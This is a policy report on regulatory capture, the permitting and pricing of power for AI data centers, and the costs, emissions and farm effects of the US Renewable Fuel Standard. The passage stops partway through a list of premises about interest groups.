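# Energy policy capture and the siting of frontier AI compute

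## Capture, mandates and how a data center gets power

Governments have a large say in what energy infrastructure gets built because they set fuel quotas, grant tax relief, approve utility prices and issue permits. Companies that stand to gain or lose try to influence these decisions. When an industry steers a law or regulator away from the public interest and toward its own, scholars call it regulatory capture. US biofuel policy is a much-debated case. The electricity supply of AI data centers is a newer one, with far more money at stake.

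Five companies expect to spend as much as $828 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Amazon plans to spend $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion and SpaceX, which includes the AI company xAI, up to $88 billion. These budgets include spending unrelated to AI, but much of the money buys frontier compute, the large clusters of AI chips on which companies train and run the most capable models. As of May 2025, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank.

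All the world's data centers together used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, up 17 percent from 2024. Consumption at sites that specialize in AI rose 50 percent. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (International Energy Agency, April 2026) projects, in its central case, that data centers will use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or some 3 percent of world demand. Their share is larger in the United States, where they used about 4.4 percent of electricity in 2023. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026) cites projections of 9 to 17 percent for 2030, a wide range that reflects how uncertain the size of the buildout is.

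### What counts as capture

People allege capture far more often than they demonstrate it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, therefore proposed a test. Anyone who claims that an industry has captured a policy should do three things:

- say what the public interest was, in a form that evidence or argument could prove wrong
- show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest
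- show that the industry acted, with intent, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

The public interest is hard to define. Some people would infer it from the repeated choices of voters and their representatives, others from an economist's estimate of gains and losses. Carpenter and Moss do not choose between these approaches, but Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that one workable standard is the statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. State laws set a standard of this kind for electricity by requiring utility rates to be "just and reasonable", though the phrase leaves regulators a great deal of discretion.

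Claims of capture usually lack proof of the industry's intent and action. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterward became US attorney general, advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law that had created a federal railroad commission. Olney wrote that the commission would increasingly take the railroads' view as it grew older. His letter records only what one interested man expected, though scholars have quoted it ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss think that the Civil Aeronautics Board, the former regulator of US airlines, comes closest to passing the whole test, but even there they find proof of what the industry did elusive. They accept that such a strict test will miss some real cases, and they prefer that to the present habit of finding capture everywhere.

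Ordinary lobbying and rent-seeking resemble capture but do not by themselves meet the test for it. *Extracting Profits from the Public* (Martin and Peskoe, 2025) reports that large technology companies have repeatedly told utility regulators that unfavorable rates could lead them to invest elsewhere. This pressure becomes capture only if regulators give way and the public is worse off as a result. Rent-seeking is spending effort to obtain a transfer through policy rather than to produce something. A group of factories that hires lawyers to shift part of a utility's fixed costs onto households is rent-seeking whether or not it succeeds, but there is no capture if it fails.

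Honest error can do as much damage as either. Developers often ask several utilities for service at once and keep their plans confidential, so forecasters can count one data center twice. A state that approves a power plant based on such a forecast has made a mistake. The case is different if the utility knew the forecast was too high. Martin and Peskoe point out that high forecasts attract investors, which can give utilities a motive to inflate them. Finally, a policy may benefit an industry that did not influence it. Slow grid connections have pushed data center developers to buy their own gas turbines, and one large manufacturer, GE Vernova, says it has sold out through 2028. These sales do not imply that turbine makers arranged the delays.

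The case of FirstEnergy, a multistate electricity company, comes closer to capture. Federal auditors found that the company had labeled lobbying costs tied to political corruption as legitimate expenses, and so passed them into customers' rates. This is good evidence of action by the company, and the concealment points to intent. Establishing capture would still require identifying the policy that the lobbying secured and showing how it affected the public.

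Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. They call it weak when an industry's influence reduces the benefit of a regulation but the public still gains on balance, and strong when the public would do better with no regulation or a complete replacement. Capture can produce more rules, but in what they call corrosive capture, companies get rules loosened or left unenforced. This distinction matters for data centers because an industry in a hurry may want a subsidy from one office and an exemption from another.

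### The tools of an energy buildout

A government that wants more of some kind of energy infrastructure can mandate it, pay for it or remove obstacles to building it. A mandate is a legal duty to buy, blend or build a set amount of something. For example, the Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) of 2005 requires minimum volumes of biofuel in transport fuel. The cost of a mandate never passes through a public budget, and if it shows up at all, it shows up in prices.

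Governments usually pay companies through the tax system. A tax credit reduces a company's tax bill by an amount that depends on what the company builds or produces, as the United States has long done for wind farms. A tax exemption waives a tax, such as the sales tax on servers. Either way, other taxpayers make up the difference. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled the finances of a 100-megawatt US data center worth roughly $10 billion over its life, and estimated that typical state tax incentives account for about $338 million of that value.

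A guaranteed return is funded through electricity bills. Regulators let a utility charge enough to recover an investment and earn a profit on it, which makes the investment safe and therefore cheap to finance. The return is not strictly guaranteed, because the law gives the utility only an opportunity to earn it. Ratepayers, meaning anyone who pays a regulated electricity bill, bear the cost.

The last tool, permit priority, costs the treasury almost nothing. Officials move a favored class of projects ahead of others, which then wait longer. In the United Arab Emirates, officials can direct state-owned utilities to put AI projects first. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend a conditional version for democracies, with faster review for developers who use clean energy or invest in the grid.

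### The regulated utility's bargain

Monopolies deliver most American electricity. An investor-owned utility gets the sole right to deliver power in its territory. In return, it must get its prices and investments approved by the state's public utility commission (PUC). Governors appoint the commissioners in most states, and voters elect them in ten.

The commission sets prices in a proceeding called a rate case. The utility files its accounts and asks for a total sum, its revenue requirement, which in simplified form is:

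revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + (allowed rate of return × rate base)

The rate base is the money that a utility has invested in wires, substations and plants and has not yet recovered. Suppose a utility spends $100 million on repair crews. It collects $100 million from customers and makes no profit. If it spends the same amount on a substation, it collects the $100 million gradually, as depreciation, and each year it also earns a return on the part it has not yet recovered. At an allowed rate of 7 percent, the return is $7 million in the first year. The utility uses some of that to pay interest to its lenders and keeps the rest for shareholders. As long as the allowed rate exceeds what the utility pays to raise money, it increases its profit by building more.

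The formula dates from a time when the country needed its grid to grow, and legislators wanted it to give private companies a reason to extend the grid. Companies had few opportunities to do so for many years because US electricity demand grew by only 0.1 percent a year between 2005 and 2019, according to figures that Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid cite. Between 2020 and 2025 it grew by about 1.7 percent a year, with data centers among the causes. A customer who needs new substations and lines gives a utility an opportunity to enlarge its rate base.

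The commission is supposed to catch spending that the public does not need. It works at a disadvantage because the utility starts the case and holds the records everyone else must rely on. Once the commission sets the total, customer groups argue over how to divide it, since a smaller share for one means a larger share for another.

### From land purchase to running chips

PJM, the largest regional grid operator in the United States, runs the transmission grid and power market of the mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest. A developer might want to run a 500-megawatt AI data center there. At full load, the site would draw half the output of a typical nuclear plant, or about 4.4 terawatt-hours a year. Most existing data centers draw less than 100 megawatts.

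The Utah Legislature's handout *Overview of state and local approvals in Utah* (2026), subtitled "No single agency approves a data center," describes the state's process in unusual detail. Utah lies outside the regional grid operators' territory and other states set different thresholds, but the way Utah divides approvals among agencies is broadly typical.

After buying land, or an option on it, a developer needs the local government's consent to use the land for a data center. If the zoning already allows one, county staff check the plans against existing standards, generally without a hearing. Otherwise, the developer must ask local officials to rezone the land, and residents get a public hearing. Building and fire officials then review the structure, the fuel tanks and the batteries. A state can change this process. In Utah, the Military Installation Development Authority applies its own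 land-use rules instead of the county's in its project areas.

**The utility and the grid operator.** The developer will normally have approached the utility already. A customer this size is a large load, meaning its demand is big enough to need its own grid study. The threshold varies from about 10 to 75 megawatts. *Understanding Large Load Interconnection*, a guide from the energy research nonprofit RMI, describes six steps. The developer first tells the utility where the site is, how many megawatts it needs, at what voltage and by when. It then submits a formal request, often with a fee. Engineers from the company that owns the transmission lines next carry out three studies in coordination with the grid operator. The feasibility study gives a rough cost and date. For the system impact study, the engineers simulate the grid with the new load, for instance at summer and winter peaks, and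 list the lines and transformers that would need upgrading. The facilities study turns that list into construction drawings. If the developer still wants to go ahead, it signs an interconnection agreement and often puts up a large financial security.

Markets and separate planning processes deal with whether the region has enough power plants to serve the site. None of these studies settles that question or sets the price of the electricity.

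The state public utility commission (PUC) oversees the price a data center pays for power. A very large customer may take service under a tariff, which is a set of published terms, or negotiate a special contract with the utility. Special contracts often need the commission's approval, and utilities commonly ask the commission to keep them confidential. How much of the cost other ratepayers bear depends heavily on the terms of the tariff or contract. The commission's role also varies. Utah lets projects of 100 megawatts or more get power from sources other than the incumbent utility, and some private arrangements there involve the commission barely or not at all.

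The **Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC)** regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power. It approves the grid operator's rules and the methods for dividing transmission costs across a region, but it doesn't issue the developer a permit. In June 2026 FERC ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules for connecting large loads. It had never before asserted jurisdiction over the connection of retail customers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom*. States still control the terms of retail sales, who may make them, and siting and construction (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC orders regional grid operators to justify or reform tariff provisions*, 2026). The operators have since filed their answers, and PJM has proposed to study new loads and new power plants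 together in a single one-year review (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026).

Data centers keep backup generators, typically diesel, and diesel engines without pollution controls emit a lot of nitrogen oxides and soot. In Utah a site needs an approval order from the state air regulator once its emissions of any of the common regulated pollutants reach 5 tons a year. The public has at least 30 days to comment on the draft order. Some projects must first monitor the local air, which can add about a year.

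The air permit matters much more if the developer chooses behind-the-meter power, which is generated on the customer's own site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that this can bring the first chips online a year or more sooner. The IEA is less sure that on-site power works at scale, given the shortage of turbines. It also calculates that a data center needs 30 to 70 percent more on-site gas capacity than its demand, to allow for breakdowns and swings in load. This developer would therefore need 650 to 850 megawatts of generators.

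Estimates of how long it takes to build and power a data center differ, mostly because they cover different periods. Phillips-Robins and colleagues define "time to power" as the time from a project's approval to running chips, which usually arrive near the end of construction, and put it at about 24 months for a major US operator. That figure leaves out early land permitting and includes sites that generate their own electricity. Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center* uses the same term for the wait between the first request to the utility and delivery of the full contracted power, and gives a national average of four years, up from 12 to 18 months in 2022. The building itself takes 18 to 24 months. *Data Center Zoning & Land Use Considerations*, from the contractors' association AGC, allows 24 to more than 60 months for the utility's part. A developer who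 depends on the grid could easily finish a building before there is power to run it.

### What is in dispute

Because approvals are spread across many bodies, an industry that wants favors has to ask for them in several places, while an opponent may need only one refusal. Some observers conclude that organized interests steer energy policy, because a few companies with a great deal to gain will outwork a public whose members each lose a little. Others think that politicians act first, for their own reasons, such as jobs or national security, and that the interests follow. A policy then creates or strengthens the groups that later defend or attack it, which political scientists call policy feedback. Still others see obstruction as the greater danger, because opponents and slow procedures stop things the public needs, and the losses from what never got built are easy to overlook.

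The biofuel mandate has a record of some two decades against which to check these views. For data centers, the choice between them turns on five questions of fact:

- Who pays for the power that data centers use, their owners or other ratepayers?
- What moves the siting of compute, and do subsidies and energy rules change it much?
- Who decides which large loads get connected, the states or FERC?
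- What does the location of a data center give a government, in particular any power to oversee the AI that runs inside?
- Can a government withdraw its support once an industry has grown up around it?

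## How the US biofuel mandate works and what it delivered

Congress created the RFS in 2005 and greatly enlarged it in 2007. Companies that refine or import gasoline and diesel must meet the yearly volumes, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs the program. Gerveni, Hubbs and colleagues (2026), in *The Biofuels Blueprint*, list its three goals: to improve energy security by making more fuel at home, to develop new fuels with low greenhouse-gas emissions, and to support rural economies by raising demand for crops. Corn ethanol could serve energy security and farmers almost at once because companies already knew how to make it, but in 2007 hardly anyone made the low-emission fuels on an industrial scale.

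### Four nested fuel categories

The 2007 law sorts biofuels by their lifecycle emissions, which include everything emitted from growing the crop to burning the fuel. Each category requires a fuel's emissions to be lower than those of gasoline or diesel by a minimum percentage.

| Category | Minimum cut in emissions | Typical fuels | Requirements it can count toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cellulosic biofuel | 60% | Gas from landfills and manure, ethanol from corn kernel fiber | Cellulosic, advanced, total |
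| Biomass-based diesel | 50% | Biodiesel and renewable diesel from soybean oil, used cooking oil or animal fat | Biomass-based diesel, advanced, total |
| Other advanced biofuel | 50% | Sugarcane ethanol | Advanced, total |
| Conventional biofuel | 20% | Corn ethanol | Total only |

The fuel categories are nested, so a cleaner fuel can take the place of a dirtier one but not the reverse. The statute sets a total volume and an advanced volume but none for conventional fuel, and corn ethanol may make up the difference. For 2022 the statutory total was 36 billion gallons, of which 21 billion had to be advanced, leaving up to 15 billion for corn ethanol.

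Plants whose construction began by December 19, 2007 are exempt from the 20 percent threshold, according to EPA's *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2026), the rule for 2026 and 2027. Ethanol capacity grew fastest between 2005 and 2010, so a good part of the industry is presumably exempt.

### Credits, and the percentage each refiner owes

Refiners use a tradable credit, the Renewable Identification Number (RIN), to prove that they have complied with the mandate. Companies create RINs when they make or import biofuel. A gallon of ethanol earns one RIN. A gallon of biodiesel earns 1.5, and renewable diesel has earned 1.6 or 1.7, because these fuels contain more energy. The RIN stays with the biofuel until a blender mixes that fuel into gasoline or diesel. The blender can then detach the RIN and sell it, so a refiner that blends no biofuel can comply by buying credits from companies that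 do.

At the end of the year, refiners and importers hand in the RINs they owe, and EPA retires them. A RIN can be used for the year it was created or the year after, but the previous year's RINs may cover no more than 20 percent of a company's obligation. A company that falls short can carry the deficit forward for one year.

The law sets national volumes, but no refiner knows in advance what share of the country's fuel it will sell. EPA therefore turns each volume into a percentage:

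percentage = RVO / ((G + D − R) − SRE) × 100

- RVO, short for renewable volume obligation, is the required volume of a category of biofuel, in RINs.
- G is the gasoline that federal forecasters expect the country to use that year, without Alaska, which opted out of the program.
- D is the diesel they expect it to use, on the same basis.
- R is the biofuel within G and D.
- SRE is the gasoline and diesel that EPA expects exempt small refineries to produce.

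For 2024, EPA set the total at 21.54 billion RINs and the percentage at 12.5. It expected no small refinery exemptions at the time, so SRE was zero, and the two published figures imply that G + D − R came to about 172.3 billion gallons:

21.54 / (172.3 − 0) × 100 = 12.5

A refiner that made 1 billion gallons of petroleum fuel in 2024 thus owed 125 million RINs. The same calculation for each category divides this into 6.3 million cellulosic RINs, 28.2 million for biomass-based diesel, 3.4 million for other advanced fuels and 87.1 million that could come from corn ethanol. (EPA later lowered the cellulosic part.)

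A refinery counts as small if it processes no more than 75,000 barrels of crude oil a day, and it can ask EPA for an exemption on the ground of "disproportionate economic hardship." Suppose EPA had expected to exempt 7.55 billion gallons of fuel in 2024, which is what EPA now projects for each of 2026 and 2027. The denominator shrinks and the percentage rises:

21.54 / (172.3 − 7.55) × 100 = 13.1

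The refiner with 1 billion gallons would then owe almost 131 million RINs, nearly 6 million more than before, even though its own business had not changed.

This happens only if EPA anticipates the exemptions. If it grants them after setting the percentage, the other refiners owe no more than before and the national total falls. In the example, 12.5 percent of the remaining 164.75 billion gallons is about 20.6 billion RINs, so biofuel producers lose almost a billion RINs of demand. Refiners and biofuel producers therefore lobby hard over the number and timing of exemptions.

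Exemptions for 2023 to 2025 came late. In August 2025 EPA ruled on 175 petitions at once, some years old, and granted 140 in full or in half. It granted another 14 that November. The agency estimates that exemptions for the three years, including those it still expects to grant for 2025, total 2.89 billion RINs. To recover most of this lost demand, it added 70 percent of that total to the numerator of the formula for 2026 and 2027, which raises the percentage for every refiner without an exemption.

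### The 10 percent blend wall

For most of the program's history, federal rules have limited ordinary gasoline to 10 percent ethanol, a blend known as E10. When Congress wrote the law, forecasters commonly expected Americans to use around 150 billion gallons of gasoline in 2015. Ten percent of that is 15 billion gallons, and the law caps conventional biofuel at that amount from 2015 on. But gasoline use started to fall almost immediately because of high oil prices and the recession that began in late 2007. By 2013 the conventional requirement exceeded the "blend wall", the most ethanol that the country's E10 could hold.

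Drivers could have used more ethanol by buying E15, which contains up to 15 percent ethanol, or E85, which contains up to 85 percent, but few stations sold either. Refiners found it cheaper to fill the gap with surplus credits from biomass-based diesel, which the nesting rules allow.

Until 2012 a conventional RIN usually cost a few cents, but in the first half of 2013 the price passed $1. Once refiners needed diesel credits to meet the conventional requirement, holders of ethanol credits had no reason to sell them for less than the price of diesel credits. The two prices converged and have stayed close for long periods since.

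The price of the diesel credit itself depends on how much more biodiesel costs than the fuel it replaces. Gerveni and colleagues model it as:

RIN price = (B − (0.927 × P + C)) / 1.5, or zero if that is negative

B is the wholesale price of a gallon of biodiesel, P is the price of petroleum diesel, and C is the federal tax credit for blending biodiesel, which was $1 a gallon in most years until it ended after 2024. The factor 0.927 adjusts for biodiesel's lower energy content, and dividing by 1.5 converts gallons to RINs. If biodiesel costs $4.50 and diesel $3, the blender loses 72 cents a gallon after the tax credit, so each RIN must be worth about 48 cents to cover that loss.

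This simple formula accounts for 74 percent of the variation in diesel RIN prices since 2011. For conventional RINs, an ethanol formula before 2013 and the diesel formula afterward account for 78 percent. These results are good evidence against the common complaint that speculators set the price. Politics can still affect prices, though, because traders also bet on EPA's next rule and on whether Congress will renew a tax credit.

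Even a small gap between the conventional requirement and the blend wall can be very expensive, because it raises the price of every conventional credit, including those for ethanol that refiners would have blended anyway. Gerveni and colleagues recalculated the program's costs for 2013 to 2023 as if the requirement had never exceeded the blend wall, and the total fell from $182 billion to $67 billion. The gap was only 6.3 billion gallons over those years, so each gallon of it added about $18. Most of that $18 came from higher prices for existing credits, not from the cost of making fuel, and it moved money between companies and, in part, back to drivers.

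EPA still sets the conventional volume at 15 billion gallons, arguing that expensive credits make high-ethanol blends cheaper relative to ordinary gasoline and give stations a reason to install pumps for them. The incentive is real but has worked slowly. More than a decade after the country reached the blend wall, EPA expects E10 to make up about 97 percent of gasoline sales in 2026 and 2027.

### What became of the 36 billion gallons

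The Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* (2026) gives the volumes in the statute alongside those that EPA finally required. A selection, in billions of gallons:

| Year | Total in statute | Total required by EPA | Cellulosic in statute | Cellulosic required by EPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 12.95 | 12.95 | 0.10 | 0.0065 |
| 2013 | 16.55 | 16.55 | 1.00 | 0.0008 |
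| 2016 | 22.25 | 18.11 | 4.25 | 0.23 |
| 2019 | 28.00 | 19.92 | 8.50 | 0.42 |
| 2022 | 36.00 | 20.63 | 16.00 | 0.63 |

In 2022 EPA required 57 percent of the volume Congress had written into law. The entire shortfall, 15.37 billion gallons, was in cellulosic fuel. EPA required the rest of the mandate at the statutory level, although biomass-based diesel had to make up part of the volume meant for corn ethanol.

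Cellulosic ethanol comes from woody plant material such as stalks, grasses and wood waste, so it need not compete with food. Companies built several factories but struggled to produce even a few million gallons of liquid fuel. Most of what now qualifies as cellulosic fuel is gas from landfills and manure, which powers trucks and buses that run on natural gas. Landfill gas qualifies because some of it comes from rotting paper. Cellulosic credits passed 1 billion for the first time in 2024, and EPA says the number of vehicles able to burn the gas now limits further growth.

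If EPA projects a shortfall in cellulosic biofuel production, it must by law lower the cellulosic requirement to match, and it may lower the advanced and total requirements by up to the same amount. It can also reduce any required volume that would severely harm the economy or environment, or for which there is "inadequate domestic supply." A narrower provision allows EPA to cut the biomass-based diesel requirement by up to 15 percent for up to 60 days.

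EPA cited "inadequate supply" to lower the 2016 total, but a federal appeals court rejected its reading of that phrase in 2017. To make up part of the reduction, EPA added 250 million gallons to the requirement in 2022 and again in 2023.

The reasons cellulosic fuel failed are hard to establish. The Congressional Research Service cites slow technical progress, limited federal assistance and the time EPA took to approve new fuels, among other causes. The waivers may also have contributed, because a company deciding whether to build a plant could see that the requirement would fall to whatever the industry managed to produce. EPA concedes that retroactive waivers can discourage investment. EPA has continued to overestimate production, and had to cut the cellulosic requirement from 1.09 to 1.01 billion RINs for 2024 and from 1.38 to 1.21 billion for 2025.

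Renewable diesel did much better. It is chemically close to petroleum diesel, and producers make it from the same oils and fats as biodiesel. The RINs it generated rose from 1.6 billion in 2020 to 6 billion in 2024. The RFS, federal tax credits and California's low-carbon fuel program all contributed to this growth, and California's program drew much of the fuel to that state.

The volumes alone do not show how much ethanol the mandate added. Low RIN prices before 2013 imply that refiners wanted ethanol for E10 with little push from the RFS. Ethanol raises octane and replaced the additive MTBE, oil was expensive, and refiners could claim a tax credit for ethanol until the end of 2011. EPA assumes in its latest analysis that practically all gasoline would still contain 10 percent ethanol in 2026 and 2027 without the program. EPA attributes this partly to the industry's past investments, so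 the analysis does not show how large the industry would be if there had never been a mandate. At a minimum, the RFS protects ethanol producers when oil is very cheap. In Gerveni and colleagues' model, ethanol loses its price advantage in E10 when crude falls to about $40 a barrel.

### What the $201 billion measures

Gerveni and colleagues also produced the best-known estimate of the program's cost, $201.1 billion for 2011 through 2023, in 2023 dollars. They first calculated the price of the bundle of RINs that a refiner owes on each gallon. If the rules require 0.075 ethanol RINs at 50 cents and 0.01 biodiesel RINs at $1, the bundle costs 4.75 cents. They then multiplied each year's average bundle price by the gallons of gasoline and diesel under obligation and adjusted for inflation. The annual cost ranged from $2.6 billion in 2011 to $34.2 billion in 2022, mostly because RIN prices varied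 widely. An endnote in the same paper gives $174.8 billion for the same years without explaining the difference. That may be the total before the inflation adjustment.

The estimate is the market value of the credits (RINs) that refiners and importers had to turn in. It is a gross figure that doesn't subtract the income other companies earned from selling RINs, so it doesn't show who ultimately paid. It also excludes the savings from using ethanol in place of costlier octane additives, and any benefit from lower emissions. Nor does it include what taxpayers spent on biofuel tax credits or the cost of California's fuel program. Both held RIN prices down, so the total cost of US biofuel policy was higher than this estimate.

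Refiners appear to recover the cost of RINs. Road diesel and heating oil are nearly the same product, but only road diesel carries a RIN obligation. Gerveni and colleagues compared their daily prices on the Gulf Coast from 2013 to 2025 and found that the difference tracked the price of the RIN bundle almost perfectly. Some small refiners say they cannot pass on the full cost, and Gerveni and colleagues accept that this could be true in isolated markets.

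Drivers pay more for the petroleum in their fuel and less for the biofuel, because blenders who sell RINs can afford to discount it. With a bundle at 5 cents and an ethanol RIN at 50 cents, the change in the price of a gallon of E10 is:

0.9 × 5 cents − 0.1 × 50 cents = −0.5 cents

The driver in this example saves half a cent. Using actual prices and assuming full pass-through, Gerveni and colleagues calculate that the RFS added about 1 cent a gallon to the price of E10 on average between 2011 and 2025. Octane savings of 4 to 7 cents would more than offset that, though refiners might well have used ethanol for octane without a mandate. Studies of individual markets find that sellers sometimes keep part of the discount, especially on E85. Diesel users do worse when RINs are expensive, because a typical blend has only 5 percent biodiesel to offset the charge on the other 95 percent.

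The figures of $201 billion and a cent a gallon can both be right, because much of the money passed from drivers to refiners to blenders and back to drivers. Most of the rest paid for making diesel from vegetable oil and fat, which cost more than making it from crude.

That part is about to grow. EPA projects that its 2026–27 volumes will raise the price of diesel in 2027 by as much as 22 cents a gallon, or about 6 percent, compared with no RFS. The agency acknowledges that their costs are significant and exceed the benefits it can express in dollars. It approved the volumes anyway because the law lets it weigh factors that have no price, such as rural development.

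EPA does put a dollar value on energy security, at about $3.69 for each barrel of oil imports avoided, or roughly 9 cents a gallon. The United States went from net imports of 9.4 million barrels of petroleum a day in 2010 to net exports of 2.4 million in 2024, but biofuels contributed little to that change and shale oil far more. Fifteen billion gallons of ethanol a year is about 1 million barrels a day, less in energy terms, and the country already used most of that amount in 2010.

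### Whether corn ethanol cuts emissions

Corn takes carbon dioxide out of the air as it grows, and burning the ethanol returns it. The effect on land is harder to assess. If ethanol raises the price of corn, farmers somewhere may plow up grassland to grow more of it, which releases carbon from the soil. Including that carbon can make estimates of ethanol's emissions much higher than those that count only farms, distilleries and trucks.

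Lark, Hendricks, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Environmental Outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard*, tried to measure this effect for the 2007 expansion of the law. They put the extra demand at 5.5 billion gallons of ethanol a year, then estimated how much it raised crop prices, how farmers responded, and how much carbon the newly planted land gave off. They concluded that the expansion increased the area under corn by 8.7 percent and total cropland by 2.4 percent between 2008 and 2016. Counting the carbon from that land, they found that ethanol's emissions were no lower than gasoline's and probably at least 24 percent higher.

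Defenders of ethanol cite very different numbers. Lee, Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2021), at the federal Argonne National Laboratory, estimated in their *Retrospective Analysis of the U.S. Corn Ethanol Industry* that ethanol's emissions were 44 to 52 percent below gasoline's. Researchers from Argonne, Purdue University and elsewhere, led by the economist Farzad Taheripour, also criticized Lark's paper within weeks of its publication. They argued that it overstated how much land farmers converted because of the RFS, and that much of this land had been cropland before and so had less carbon to lose than the paper assumed. They also said Lark's team had counted some fertilizer emissions twice. Lark's team replied and stood by its result.

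Both sides broadly accept that distilleries have become more efficient. They disagree about the price response, the history of the converted fields and the carbon in the soil, none of which anyone can observe nationwide. EPA compared five leading models in 2023 and found that their estimates of land-use change varied significantly, according to the Congressional Research Service. The estimates differed partly because some models add up emissions along a supply chain, while others simulate how whole economies react.

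In June 2025 a federal appeals court faulted EPA's handling of this evidence, saying the agency had "disregarded the results of its own literature review without adequate explanation." The court therefore returned the 2023–2025 rule to EPA but left it in force. For its next rule, EPA published three estimates of the average annual change in emissions through 2055 from the new volumes: an increase of 1 million metric tons, a decrease of 17 million and a decrease of 31 million. These figures mainly concern diesel substitutes, since EPA assumes that most of the ethanol would be used regardless of the rule. The agency said it was giving less weight to climate than in earlier rules and more to energy security, jobs and rural development.

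If refiners would have blended the ethanol anyway, the RFS neither caused grassland to be plowed nor displaced gasoline. Lark's result counts against the program only to the extent that the 2007 law caused the extra 5.5 billion gallons. The low RIN prices before 2013 are a reason to doubt that it caused all of them, though a guaranteed market may have encouraged companies to build distilleries in the first place. The evidence so far doesn't prove that corn ethanol has a large climate benefit, and the claim that it is worse than gasoline depends on contested estimates of land conversion.

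### Corn prices and farm income

Estimates of the effect on corn prices differ just as widely. Lark and colleagues attribute a 30 percent increase to the 2007 expansion. Carter, Rausser and Smith (2017), in *Commodity Storage and the Market Effects of Biofuel Policies*, found a similar increase, but Smith is an author of both papers, so the two estimates are not independent. Taheripour, Baumes and Tyner (2022), in *Economic Impacts of the U.S. Renewable Fuel Standard*, found that all biofuel production together raised crop prices by 1.1 to 5.5 percent from 2004 to 2011, and attributed only a tenth of that increase to the RFS.

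Part of the gap arises because Taheripour and colleagues modeled a market in which farmers have had years to plant more, which brings prices back down. Another part arises because the teams attribute different amounts of ethanol to the mandate. EPA uses a rule of thumb from the research literature that an extra billion gallons of corn ethanol raises the corn price by 3 percent. This rule gives an increase of 16 or 17 percent for the 5.5 billion gallons in Lark's paper, about half of Lark's estimate, and 1.5 percent for half a billion gallons.

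The program's supporters want higher crop prices. RFD-TV's *EPA Finalizes Long-Awaited “Set 2” Renewable Fuel Standards* quotes Geoff Cooper, head of the Renewable Fuels Association, an ethanol trade group, as saying that the 2026–27 rule would boost the farm economy and reduce fuel prices. EPA claims that the rule will generate more than $10 billion for rural economies and over 100,000 jobs. The agency estimates jobs largely by multiplying the extra gallons by jobs-per-gallon figures from earlier studies. This method is suited to counting jobs gained along the biofuel supply chain, but it is a poor way to find jobs lost elsewhere due to higher fuel or food prices.

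Higher corn prices help farmers who sell corn and hurt those who feed it to hogs. The new volumes should have a larger effect on soybean oil prices. EPA expects the oil to rise to around 60 cents a pound, compared with about 40 cents in the Department of Agriculture's projections. That would help soybean growers and the plants that crush the beans, but hurt food companies. EPA expects only modest effects on grocery bills because crops account for a small part of retail food prices.

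The evidence supports the defenders' claim that farm income rose. Biofuel demand has raised crop prices, which has benefited crop growers and owners of farmland. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the mandate rather than from expensive oil and the tax credits. The mandate could plausibly account for a small share of the gain or most of it.

### The volumes for 2026 and 2027

The statutory volumes ran out after 2022, but the law has no end date. EPA now sets the volumes itself after considering factors that include the environment, energy security, fuel costs and food prices. It set volumes for 2023 through 2025 in one rule. The rule for 2026 and 2027 came out in March 2026, well past the legal deadlines. On May 29, American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers (2026), the refiners' trade association, petitioned a federal appeals court to review it.

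News reports give two different totals for each year. DTN, an agricultural news service, reports 26.81 billion gallons for 2026 in DTN's *RFS Final Rule* (2026). The law firm Beveridge & Diamond gives 25.82 billion RINs in *EPA Finalizes Record-High 2026–2027 Renewable Fuel Standard Volume Obligations*. Both are correct. The larger number includes the volumes that EPA reallocated from its earlier exemptions of small refineries, as the agency's own summary, *Final Renewable Fuel Standards for 2026 and 2027* (2026), makes clear. In billions of RINs:

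| Category | 2026 base | 2026 reallocated | 2026 total | 2027 base | 2027 reallocated | 2027 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cellulosic biofuel | 1.36 | 0 | 1.36 | 1.43 | 0 | 1.43 |
| Biomass-based diesel | 8.86 | 0.21 | 9.07 | 8.95 | 0.25 | 9.20 |
| All advanced biofuel | 10.82 | 0.28 | 11.10 | 10.98 | 0.34 | 11.32 |
| All renewable fuel | 25.82 | 0.99 | 26.81 | 25.98 | 1.04 | 27.02 |

The categories are nested, so the rows overlap and do not add up to the last row. In both years the base total exceeds the advanced volume by exactly 15 billion, the old cap on conventional biofuel. EPA expects ethanol to fall short of 15 billion again and diesel substitutes to make up the difference.

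Even the base volume for 2026 is almost 16 percent above the 22.33 billion RINs required for 2025, and nearly all of the increase is in biomass-based diesel. EPA chose the volumes to match what domestic plants can produce. It had also proposed to give imported fuel, and fuel made from foreign crops or oils, only half the usual RINs, but has postponed this until 2028 or shortly after.

The larger total determines how many RINs refiners owe, but the base volume is the better guide to how much biofuel Americans will use. EPA expects refiners to cover the reallocated part with leftover credits, and they held about 3.6 billion of these after settling their accounts for 2024.

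## The view that organized interests steer energy policy

EPA approved the 2026–27 biofuel volumes even though it expected their costs to exceed the benefits it could express in dollars. Many economists would not find that surprising. In their view, a policy can last for decades while costing the public more than it returns, as long as the winners are few and well organized and each loser loses too little to notice. The argument has four premises:

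- Some policies bring large gains to a small number of people or companies.
- The same policies cost each member of the public very little.
- A small group with a lot to gain will organize, while a large group whose members each lose a little usually will not.
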